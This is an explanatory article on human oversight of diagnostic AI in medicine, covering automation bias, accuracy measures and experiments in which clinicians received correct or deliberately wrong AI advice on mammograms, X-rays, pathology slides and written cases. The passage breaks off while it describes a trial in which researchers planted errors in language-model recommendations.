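# Human Oversight of Diagnostic AI in Medicine: Automation Bias, System Failures and Irreversible Treatment

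## What diagnostic AI does and what overseeing it means

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, classify or predict disease in a particular patient, or to suggest what to do about it. Machine learning software derives its rules from large numbers of past cases, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. One system marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Another estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read a written history and propose likely diagnoses. In most of these uses, a clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it, and hospitals rely on that clinician to catch the software's errors. Overseeing diagnostic AI therefore means noticing when its advice is wrong and overriding it before the patient comes to harm.

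Most of the diagnostic AI on sale in the United States works on images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on it in September 2026, of which 1,230 belonged to radiology and 154 to cardiovascular medicine, the next largest group. He found none that uses generative AI or a language model, so the total excludes the chatbots that some doctors consult. Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who analysed an earlier edition of the list, suggests in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) that radiology leads because it already had digital images, common file standards and systems that carry scans to the person who reads them.

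The count is approximate because FDA staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the list is not comprehensive, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A device's inclusion also does not show that it improves patient outcomes. Nearly all the devices (1,553 in Mesko's count) were cleared through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a *PLOS Digital Health* study of 1,357 such devices. Researchers could link 34 to a registered prospective trial and found three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Evidence on how clinicians work with these systems comes mostly from other sources.

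### From a scan to an operation

In a lung cancer pilot in London, the AI gives its advice before doctors take any tissue. Guy's and St Thomas' (2026), the hospital trust that leads the pilot, explains that software from the company Optellum first picks out the higher-risk nodules (small lumps) on patients' scans. If a nodule needs a tissue sample, doctors take one with a robotic bronchoscope, a thin instrument they steer through the airways. The sample confirms or rules out cancer, and the team then decides what to do next.

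Suppose a patient on such a pathway has a chest scan for a persistent cough, and the software gives a nodule in her right lung a high risk score. The radiologist reading the scan is the first person able to correct a mistake. He may recognise the nodule as an old scar, or find an earlier scan on which it looked the same. If he accepts the score, he refers her to a chest clinic, where a physician takes her history and can decide to wait and scan again. If the referral was a mistake, she has had some anxious weeks and an unnecessary visit.

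A biopsy provides evidence that does not depend on the risk score, so a pathologist who examines the cells can find that the software was wrong. However, the instrument can miss a small nodule and collect healthy tissue instead, and the team must then decide whether to trust the sample or the score. AI may also be used a second time at this stage, in software that helps the pathologist assess the cells. After the biopsy, a surgeon removes part of the lung. The pathologist examines that tissue too and may find no cancer in it, but nobody can put it back. This kind of surgery is an irreversible treatment, meaning that no later step can undo its main effects.

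All of these checks apply to a patient whom the software flagged. If it had given her nodule a low score and the radiologist had agreed, the physician, the pathologist and the surgeon would not have seen her. The next chance to find the cancer would have been another scan or a new symptom, perhaps a year later. Later checks catch false alarms far better than misses, and the radiologist may be the only person overseeing the software when it misses a cancer.

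NHS England (2026) presents the pilot as a way to replace weeks of invasive testing with a single targeted procedure. This clearly benefits patients who have cancer and those waiting to hear that they do not, but it also removes some steps at which someone could have reviewed the case again. If a team ever operated based on imaging alone, human judgement would be the only check between the risk score and the operation.

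### The roles a system can take

In the London pilot, the software grades risk. Other systems are used at other stages of diagnosis, and how much a clinician can correct depends a good deal on the stage.

The least intrusive role is sorting the queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage and notification software as an aid to prioritising time-sensitive images for review by clinicians. A scan that may show a bleed in the brain moves to the top of the list, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The direct harm from an error is delay. The software can also cause indirect harm if radiologists come to treat a scan's low place in the queue as a sign that it is normal, because it then influences a diagnosis it was not designed to make.

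A system can also advise during reading. In colonoscopy, for example, detection software marks possible growths on the live video while the doctor moves the camera. Because the marks appear during the doctor's own search, they are quick to use, but it is hard to tell afterwards what the doctor would have seen alone.

A system used as a second reader produces its reading separately from a clinician's. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and software can replace one of them or provide its result after a clinician has recorded a reading. Disagreements are then visible and someone has to settle them, but agreement is harder to interpret because both readers can miss the same cancer.

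Finally, a system can decide alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a trial published in 2018. In it, software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, and no specialist checked the result at the point of care. Oversight in such a programme falls to the eye clinic that receives the referrals and to whoever follows up the people the software cleared.

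Regulators treat these differences as substantive. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from review. One of its reasons was that software for finding a lesion and software for scoring a lesion the user has already found need different methods of evaluation. Software that drafts reports may shift the boundaries again. According to a company statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), the agency has since given breakthrough designation to a product that drafts the radiology report. This designation can speed up a review but does not authorise a sale. A radiologist who edits a draft is checking findings, wording and omissions all at once.

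### What the accuracy figures mean

Three numbers describe how well a test or system performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. This last number is closest to a clinician's experience, because the clinician sees a flag and has to decide whether to believe it.

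The retinopathy software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Imagine that a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags about 87 of them correctly and another 84 people wrongly, so the positive predictive value is 51%. In a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity produces about 9 true flags and 92 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to 9%. (The two disease rates are invented for the example.)

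Staff in the second clinic will soon learn that most flags are false, and may begin to dismiss them all. They will also find that the software's negative results are almost always right, since only about one of the roughly 900 people it clears has the disease. Someone who never rechecks a negative result will therefore seem to be doing well for a long time, which is partly why missed cases are so hard to guard against.

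### Automation bias and its causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist refers a patient because the software flagged a harmless scar. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing is under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. A clinician who overrides the system may be correcting its mistake or rejecting good advice, and often only the patient's later course shows which.

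A clinician who makes a wrong decision with a wrong system might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers often count as automation bias only those cases in which a clinician was right at first and changed to a wrong answer after seeing the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view, and in both rounds they did half the images under time pressure. Their overall performance improved with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, a rate within the 6% to 11% that a 2012 review had found in other medical fields. The 7% may be somewhat too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because people who repeat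 a difficult estimate after two weeks sometimes change their answer anyway, and the experiment had no second unaided round for comparison.

One proposed cause of automation bias is limited attention. A clinician who is tired, interrupted or working through a long list has less capacity for an independent search, and following the AI's advice saves effort. The evidence for this is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. In their own experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, as the experts relied more on the AI's figure.

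Lack of attention cannot fully explain automation bias, because the bias also appears when people have only one task to do. This suggests that the effort of verification also matters. Checking a flagged spot on a scan may take seconds, since the software shows where to look. Checking that an unflagged scan is clear means searching all of it, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce. A risk score can be even harder to check, because it may combine dozens of measurements in a way that no one can repeat at the bedside. When full verification takes as much work as doing the job unaided, a busy clinician has a strong practical reason to skip it.

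The third proposed cause is anchoring, the pull of the first answer that a person sees. Researchers measure it with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move towards it from their first estimate, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Research summarised by Rosbach and colleagues puts the average weight at about 0.3, while general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk in a 2022 study gave it a weight of about 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own data, a related statistical model showed that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first judgement. Time pressure increased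 the AI's influence, though the expert's own judgement still counted for slightly more.

These weights alone do not prove bias. When two estimates are independent and about equally good, going halfway between them is sensible because it reduces a pathologist's average error. The harm comes from giving bad advice the same weight as good advice. Whether clinicians give wrong advice less weight depends on whether they have any way to tell that it is wrong.

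In this experiment, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had felt more confident working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using the AI. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a clinician's confidence while using AI is a poor sign that they have checked its output. Vigilance also has limits, because a doctor who does not know what a rare tumour looks like cannot correct software that misses it. Sánchez points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent benefits.

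### Catching one error and noticing a decline

Besides checking recommendations for individual patients, oversight has to deal with a system that has become worse as a whole. This can happen without any change to the software, a problem engineers call drift. A hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to serve an older population, or a new disease may change what a typical chest image looks like. The rules that the software derived from past cases then fit the present ones less well.

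Sánchez contrasts poor calibration with advice that plainly contradicts what a doctor can see, which the doctor can recognise at the bedside. A system is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. If the true figure has become 35 in 100, a doctor cannot tell from any single patient. Staff using a sepsis model that Sánchez discusses had not detected its poor calibration in routine use.

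A rough calculation shows why. Take a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year in a population where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. She will meet about 30 cancers. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses six of them where it used to miss three. She may find some of those herself. The others will come to light months later, possibly at another hospital, as cancers that women noticed between screening rounds. Three extra misses in 5,000 readings, spread over a year and hidden at the time, are not something that a person can feel. (These figures are again illustrative.)

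Harrison.ai's petition to the FDA had partly assumed the opposite, that radiologists would readily detect changes affecting a device's safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected it, answering, as Carey reports, that a patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis, and that in screening mammography a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. Noticing a decline requires records that link the software's outputs to patients' eventual outcomes, and someone whose job is to examine them. Even a careful clinician seeing one patient does not have those records, so if she is assigned both tasks, the second will not get done.

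### Two tests of success

There are two reasonable standards for a clinician working with AI: the team should outperform the AI alone, or it should do at least as well as clinicians without AI. People who disagree about whether oversight works are sometimes using different standards. If the team does no better than the AI alone, the clinician's review adds nothing to accuracy, though it may still serve other purposes, such as keeping a responsible person in charge or taking account of what the patient wants. If the team does worse than clinicians without AI, introducing the AI has made care worse.

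A physician working with AI can do at least as well as a physician alone but still do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

A simple formula shows what decides the result. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let c be the chance that the clinician ends up right when the AI is right, and r the chance that the clinician ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then

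team accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)·r

The first term covers cases where the clinician keeps the AI's correct answer, and the second covers cases where the clinician corrects a wrong one. Under-reliance lowers c, while commission and omission errors lower r. A clinician who always accepts the AI's advice has c = 1 and r = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI.

For illustration, suppose that c is 0.95, r is 0.30, and unaided accuracy (how often clinicians are right without the AI) is 0.80. If the AI is right 90% of the time, team accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. If the AI is right 60% of the time, team accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69.

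| AI accuracy (p) | Team accuracy | Beats the AI alone? | At least matches unaided clinicians (0.80)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.885 | No | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | Yes | No |

*Illustrative figures, with c = 0.95 and r = 0.30 throughout.*

The strongest AI in the table gives the most accurate team, but it is the only one whose accuracy falls when the clinician is involved. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI is wrong about 100, and the clinician corrects 30 of those errors. The AI is right about the other 900, but the clinician changes 45 of those correct answers to wrong ones. The weakest AI leaves the clinician many more errors to correct, so the team is much more accurate than the AI alone, but it is less accurate than the clinician alone. With these values of c and r, the team is more accurate than both the AI alone and the clinician alone only when the AI's accuracy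 is between about 0.77 and 0.86.

The top and bottom rows can also stand for one system before and after a decline. Clinicians who learned their habits when the system was right 90% of the time have no reason to change them until someone tells them that it has deteriorated, so c and r may well stay the same while team accuracy falls from 0.885 to 0.69. In practice, both c and r vary with the difficulty of the case and the clinician's experience. The cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so an r of 0.30 should be compared with clinicians' unaided accuracy on those same cases, rather than with their overall unaided accuracy of 0.80. Experiments can make this comparison. In one mammography experiment, for instance, readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

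The formula also shows why urging clinicians to be more sceptical can make the team less accurate. When the AI is right nine times in ten, a one-point drop in c cancels a nine-point gain in r. A training course that raised r from 0.30 to 0.40 would add 0.01 to team accuracy, but if it also lowered c from 0.95 to 0.93 by making clinicians more doubtful, the team would be slightly less accurate than before. The course might still be worthwhile, because accuracy counts a needless clinic visit and a needlessly removed lung lobe as one error each, though a doctor should want to be far surer of the diagnosis before removing a lobe than before arranging a visit.

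## Experiments with medical images

In a working clinic, months may pass before anyone knows which of the AI's advice was wrong, so it is hard to tell how often clinicians correct it. Experiments avoid this problem by using old scans or slides whose diagnosis is already known from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of experts. Researchers show these images to clinicians, usually called readers in such studies, with advice that is right for some images and wrong for others, and count the readers' correct answers. Some researchers invent the wrong advice, while others run real software and select images on which it fails.

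In the most informative experiments, the same readers judge the same images with and without advice, several weeks apart. If accuracy falls on the images with wrong advice, the difficulty of those images cannot explain the fall. Several well-known experiments have no unaided reading, so they can only compare accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice. This difference overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice.

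### Mammograms with invented advice

In the experiment with the most dramatic figures, radiologists never read the mammograms unaided. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code that guides what happens next. Category 2, for example, means a benign finding, and category 4 means one suspicious enough for a biopsy. The supposed AI suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave readers a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

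Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised by their effect on highly experienced ones. Experience gave some protection, most clearly when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

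Nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without the AI's advice, so the 60-point fall among the inexperienced doesn't measure how much the advice reduced their accuracy. The scoring was also strict, since choosing a neighbouring category counted as an error even if it would have led to the same next step for the patient.

The same figures also show some under-reliance, which accounts of the study rarely mention. Readers in all three groups did not follow about one in five correct suggestions. In the test set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so a reader who copied every one would have scored 70%. At that error rate, the formula for team accuracy gives about 62% for an inexperienced reader and 71% for a very experienced one.

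### Chest X-rays, with advice from a person or a machine

Readers of medical images may defer to any confident advice, whether or not it comes from a computer. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this by writing all the advice themselves and varying only its stated source, which was either an AI or an experienced radiologist. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who were less expert at reading X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with this advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. The researchers picked those two at random for each participant.

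Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. A clinician who speaks sceptically about AI may therefore still defer to it.

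This suggests that automation bias is partly an ordinary readiness to follow advice. Gaube et al. point out that human and AI advice still differ in practice, because doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves and can then question the answer.

Gaube and colleagues also call physicians susceptible if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. This was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others resisted wrong advice every time. These figures are weak evidence for distinct types of doctor, because each physician received wrong advice only twice. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would fail both times and a quarter would succeed both times, which is close to the 28% observed for each.

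Wrong advice did the most damage on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss them.

A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour included a comparison without AI help in a 2023 experiment on acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the team showed 572 hospital clinicians nine written cases with chest X-rays. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a systematically biased model, which erred in a consistent direction for certain patients.

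The clinicians were right on 73% of the cases they judged without AI. Predictions from the standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with an image-based explanation. Predictions from the biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with an explanation. Explanations, which regulators had recommended as a way to reduce errors, thus recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI could be biased in this way.

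### The mistakes of a real product

Invented errors may be more or less convincing than real ones. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues used mistakes made by a commercial product from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again with the AI six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and wrongly marked 14 healthy ones.

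For the 14 cancers that the software left unmarked, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the software, or from about 10 cancers found to 5 or 6. These misses are omission errors, which later checks are least likely to catch.

When the software falsely marked healthy women's mammograms, readers recalled fewer of these women than they had unaided, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Their specificity on these mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked a false alarm unaided. The AI marked areas on it with scores of only 10% to 35%, and just two readers then called for a recall. The low scores may have reassured readers even though the marks themselves were false alarms.

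A simpler explanation for both changes could be that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. All of them worked alone first and with the AI second, and such a shift would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking offers some evidence that the software changed how they searched. On cancers the AI had missed, readers rested their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. The difference is small, and accounts of a related finding conflict. According to the conference abstract, readers' fixations were shorter on the AI's false alarms, but according to AuntMinnie's account of the published paper, they were shorter on its misses.

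Twelve screening radiologists from 10 institutions detected breast cancer more accurately when they read mammograms with AI support than without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that, with AI support, these readers spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search. The same shift in attention could make readers more likely to miss a cancer that the software leaves unmarked, because they spend less time on unmarked tissue.

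Breast radiologists had met this problem before with computer-aided detection (CAD), earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that CAD won approval and spread widely in the United States, where insurers paid for it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the benefit people had assumed.

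*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises two of the older analyses. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

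Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that CAD raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six strongest by 14.5. Strong readers have more to lose because, unaided, they would have found many of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, which weak readers would have missed anyway. This does not contradict Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which very experienced readers did best on images with wrong advice. That experiment included no unaided reading, so it cannot show which group's performance fell most.

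### Smaller effects in pathology and radiography

Newer experiments outside mammography have found smaller losses. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias at about 7%, though that measure is narrower than the accuracy gaps in the mammography studies. The kind of answer also matters, because participants in most earlier medical experiments chose between fixed options, whereas an expert estimating the percentage of tumour cells can move partway towards the advice and still be close to the truth.

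Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them. The researchers deliberately used an AI that had performed well on its original test images but poorly on clinical ones, where it was right on 12 of 21 examinations. Fifty-four students and 40 qualified radiographers each looked at up to three examinations of arms and hands. They gave an opinion, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

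The participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, with students losing 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers 4.3. The students also said the AI's verdict had changed their minds more often (32.7% of the time, against 19.3% for the radiographers). Judging by their unaided accuracy, the participants found the examinations the AI got wrong easier than the ones it got right, so they had a good opportunity to correct it and often did.

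On X-rays that showed an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell after they saw the heatmap alone and recovered only when they saw the verdict. This adds to the doubt that Jabbour's results raised about image explanations. A heatmap shows where the software found its evidence, but a reader can easily take it as a sign that the rest of the image is clear.

These results come from difficult conditions. The researchers collected their data in 2021. 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. Unaided accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

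### When readers reject correct advice

Under-reliance is clearest when the AI is nearly always right and the readers gain little from it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), Playford, Brescacin and colleagues tested software for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severe cases may need a new valve. Five cardiologists from one American hospital read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without the AI's output. Half of the scans were of severe stenosis.

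The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4% of them without the AI and 83.8% with it, and neither this gain nor the increase in AUC, from 0.865 to 0.883, was statistically significant. They still missed about 16% of the severe cases with the correct answer on the screen. Most of these were low-gradient cases, in which the valve opening is very small but the pressure difference across it looks only moderate. The cardiologists took 4.5 minutes per scan with the AI, compared with 6 minutes without it.

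One cardiologist, who had qualified as a specialist more than five years earlier, began with a low AUC and did not improve. Playford and colleagues describe this reader's results as unchanged in one part of the paper and worse in another, and suspect that well-established reporting habits were the cause. When they excluded this cardiologist, the improvement among the other four became significant. However, excluding the reader who gained least once the results are known makes almost any tool look better.

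The AI had an advantage in achieving its perfect record, because the software automatically applies guideline thresholds for valve area and blood flow that closely match those the researchers used to define severe stenosis. In an earlier test on American patients, its sensitivity was 82.2%. It also gave a high probability of severe disease to 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, and a cardiologist who accepted every AI result would have wrongly diagnosed them with severe stenosis. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study and employs one of the researchers. Even so, the cardiologists overrode the AI on many patients who did have severe stenosis, and better software alone would not have helped those patients.

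Many systems give a probability instead of a verdict, which makes it harder to say how much a reader should rely on them. The standard method uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects its strength, as long as the pieces are independent:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the reader's evidence × strength of the AI's evidence

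Suppose that 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading of the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. The AI's output alone would multiply the odds by six. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the final odds are 18 to 9, a 67% chance. A radiologist who ignores the AI would still estimate 25%, which is far too low.

But the radiologist's evidence and the AI's come from the same X-ray. If the AI's output already reflects the shadow she noticed, and she has seen nothing else, her evidence adds nothing and the correct odds in this illustrative example are 6 to 9, or 40%. Multiplying both factors would count the shadow twice. To find the correct figure, she would need to know how far her evidence overlaps with the AI's, which no current display could easily show her and which she cannot work out from one patient. A radiologist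 can therefore give the AI too little weight on one patient and too much on the next without any change in her general trust in it.

One approach is to divide the cases between physicians and AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares physicians with an AI on chest X-rays of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI was more accurate on the easier X-rays and the physicians on the harder ones. A strategy in which the AI read every X-ray first and physicians took those where its confidence was low did better than either alone. This depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong, but the AI in Rainey and colleagues' experiment gave one wrong verdict with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

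### Why the results differ so much

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Invented | 12 of 40 | Not measured | 19.8% to 45.5%, by experience |
| Jabbour's team, respiratory failure | Biased model | Not given here | 73%, on other cases | 61.7% |
| Rainey and colleagues, arm and hand X-rays | Real errors | 9 of 21 | 62.3% | 57.5% |
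| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | Real errors | 28 of 60 | 71% | 39% |

*The last two columns cannot be compared directly between rows, because the tasks and the scoring differ.*

All these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), an experiment on written cases, 11 of 21 recommendations were wrong and participants accepted half of them. Researchers need many errors because a realistic test with one error in 50 images would give them almost no data on how readers respond. But readers may grow suspicious of a system that keeps contradicting what they see. Rainey and colleagues' participants rated their trust 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale by the end, although nobody had told them which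 verdicts were wrong. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of sensible results in a row might be less guarded, so the experiments may understate how readily she would accept the next mistake.

Researchers who invent the AI's errors can assign them to images at random, as Gaube and colleagues did, so that right and wrong advice falls on equally difficult cases. Real errors are what readers will face in practice, but they are concentrated in particular kinds of image. Having readers also assess the images without advice can separate the effect of the images' difficulty from the effect of the advice, provided that the readers have not changed in other ways between rounds.

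Experience usually helps readers resist wrong advice from the AI, but it can also lead to the fixed habits that Playford and colleagues suspected in their cardiologist. A senior reader who overrides the AI more often will correct more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice.

Finally, no patient depends on the answers in these experiments. Readers may take less care than they would with a real patient, or more because they know that researchers are watching, and nobody has shown which way this shifts the results. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based test captures little of the risk in a real decision.

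### From experimental errors to harm in patients

The fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the software missed, and researchers deliberately filled the test set with them. The fall therefore does not mean that AI makes radiologists miss a third of cancers.

In a hypothetical screening of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer and the software misses 6 of the cancers. If Taib and colleagues' figures held in the clinic, a single reader would find about 4 of those 6 alone but only about 2 with the AI. The software marks the other 54. If those marks raise the reader's sensitivity from 80% to 85%, the reader finds nearly three more cancers, which slightly outweighs the loss of two. If they raise it only to 83%, the reader finds fewer than two more, which does not quite make up for the loss. (The screening population and the gains in sensitivity are invented.) The net effect depends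 on how much the correct marks help and on the software's real miss rate, which an experiment with planted errors cannot measure because its designers choose how many errors to plant.

The experiments also do not follow a case through the later steps that might correct a wrong reading, so they do not measure how many wrong readings end in a delayed diagnosis or an unnecessary operation. Sánchez therefore classes the evidence from simulated reading as hypothesis-generating and says it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Researchers have to follow patients to measure that harm, as the Swedish screening trial did when it counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

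## Experiments with written cases and language models

A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can look at the marked spot, but advice from a language model usually comes as a few paragraphs that name a diagnosis, list the findings that support it and give reasons against the alternatives. These reasons may persuade a doctor who would have rejected the diagnosis without them. Sánchez considers it plausible that such text makes automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured writing can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

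The reasons a language model gives can also be false. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements with no basis in the material the user supplied. A false mark on a scan at least points to real tissue, but written advice can cite a test that nobody ordered. To catch such errors, the doctor has to compare the advice with the case line by line. She also has to notice any finding the advice leaves out, with nothing in the text to prompt her. A thorough check is therefore close to working out the diagnosis again.

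The AI's advice also depends on what the doctor types. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with an AI. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's list. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. If a doctor tells a language model what she suspects and it agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion.

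### The invented electromyogram

A trial in Lahore, Pakistan, tested how well doctors catch errors of this kind. Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes (written patient cases) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors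 should be able to identify.

One vignette, which Bihorac takes from the trial's supplement, described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of the electrical activity in muscles, as evidence, but the vignette didn't include one.

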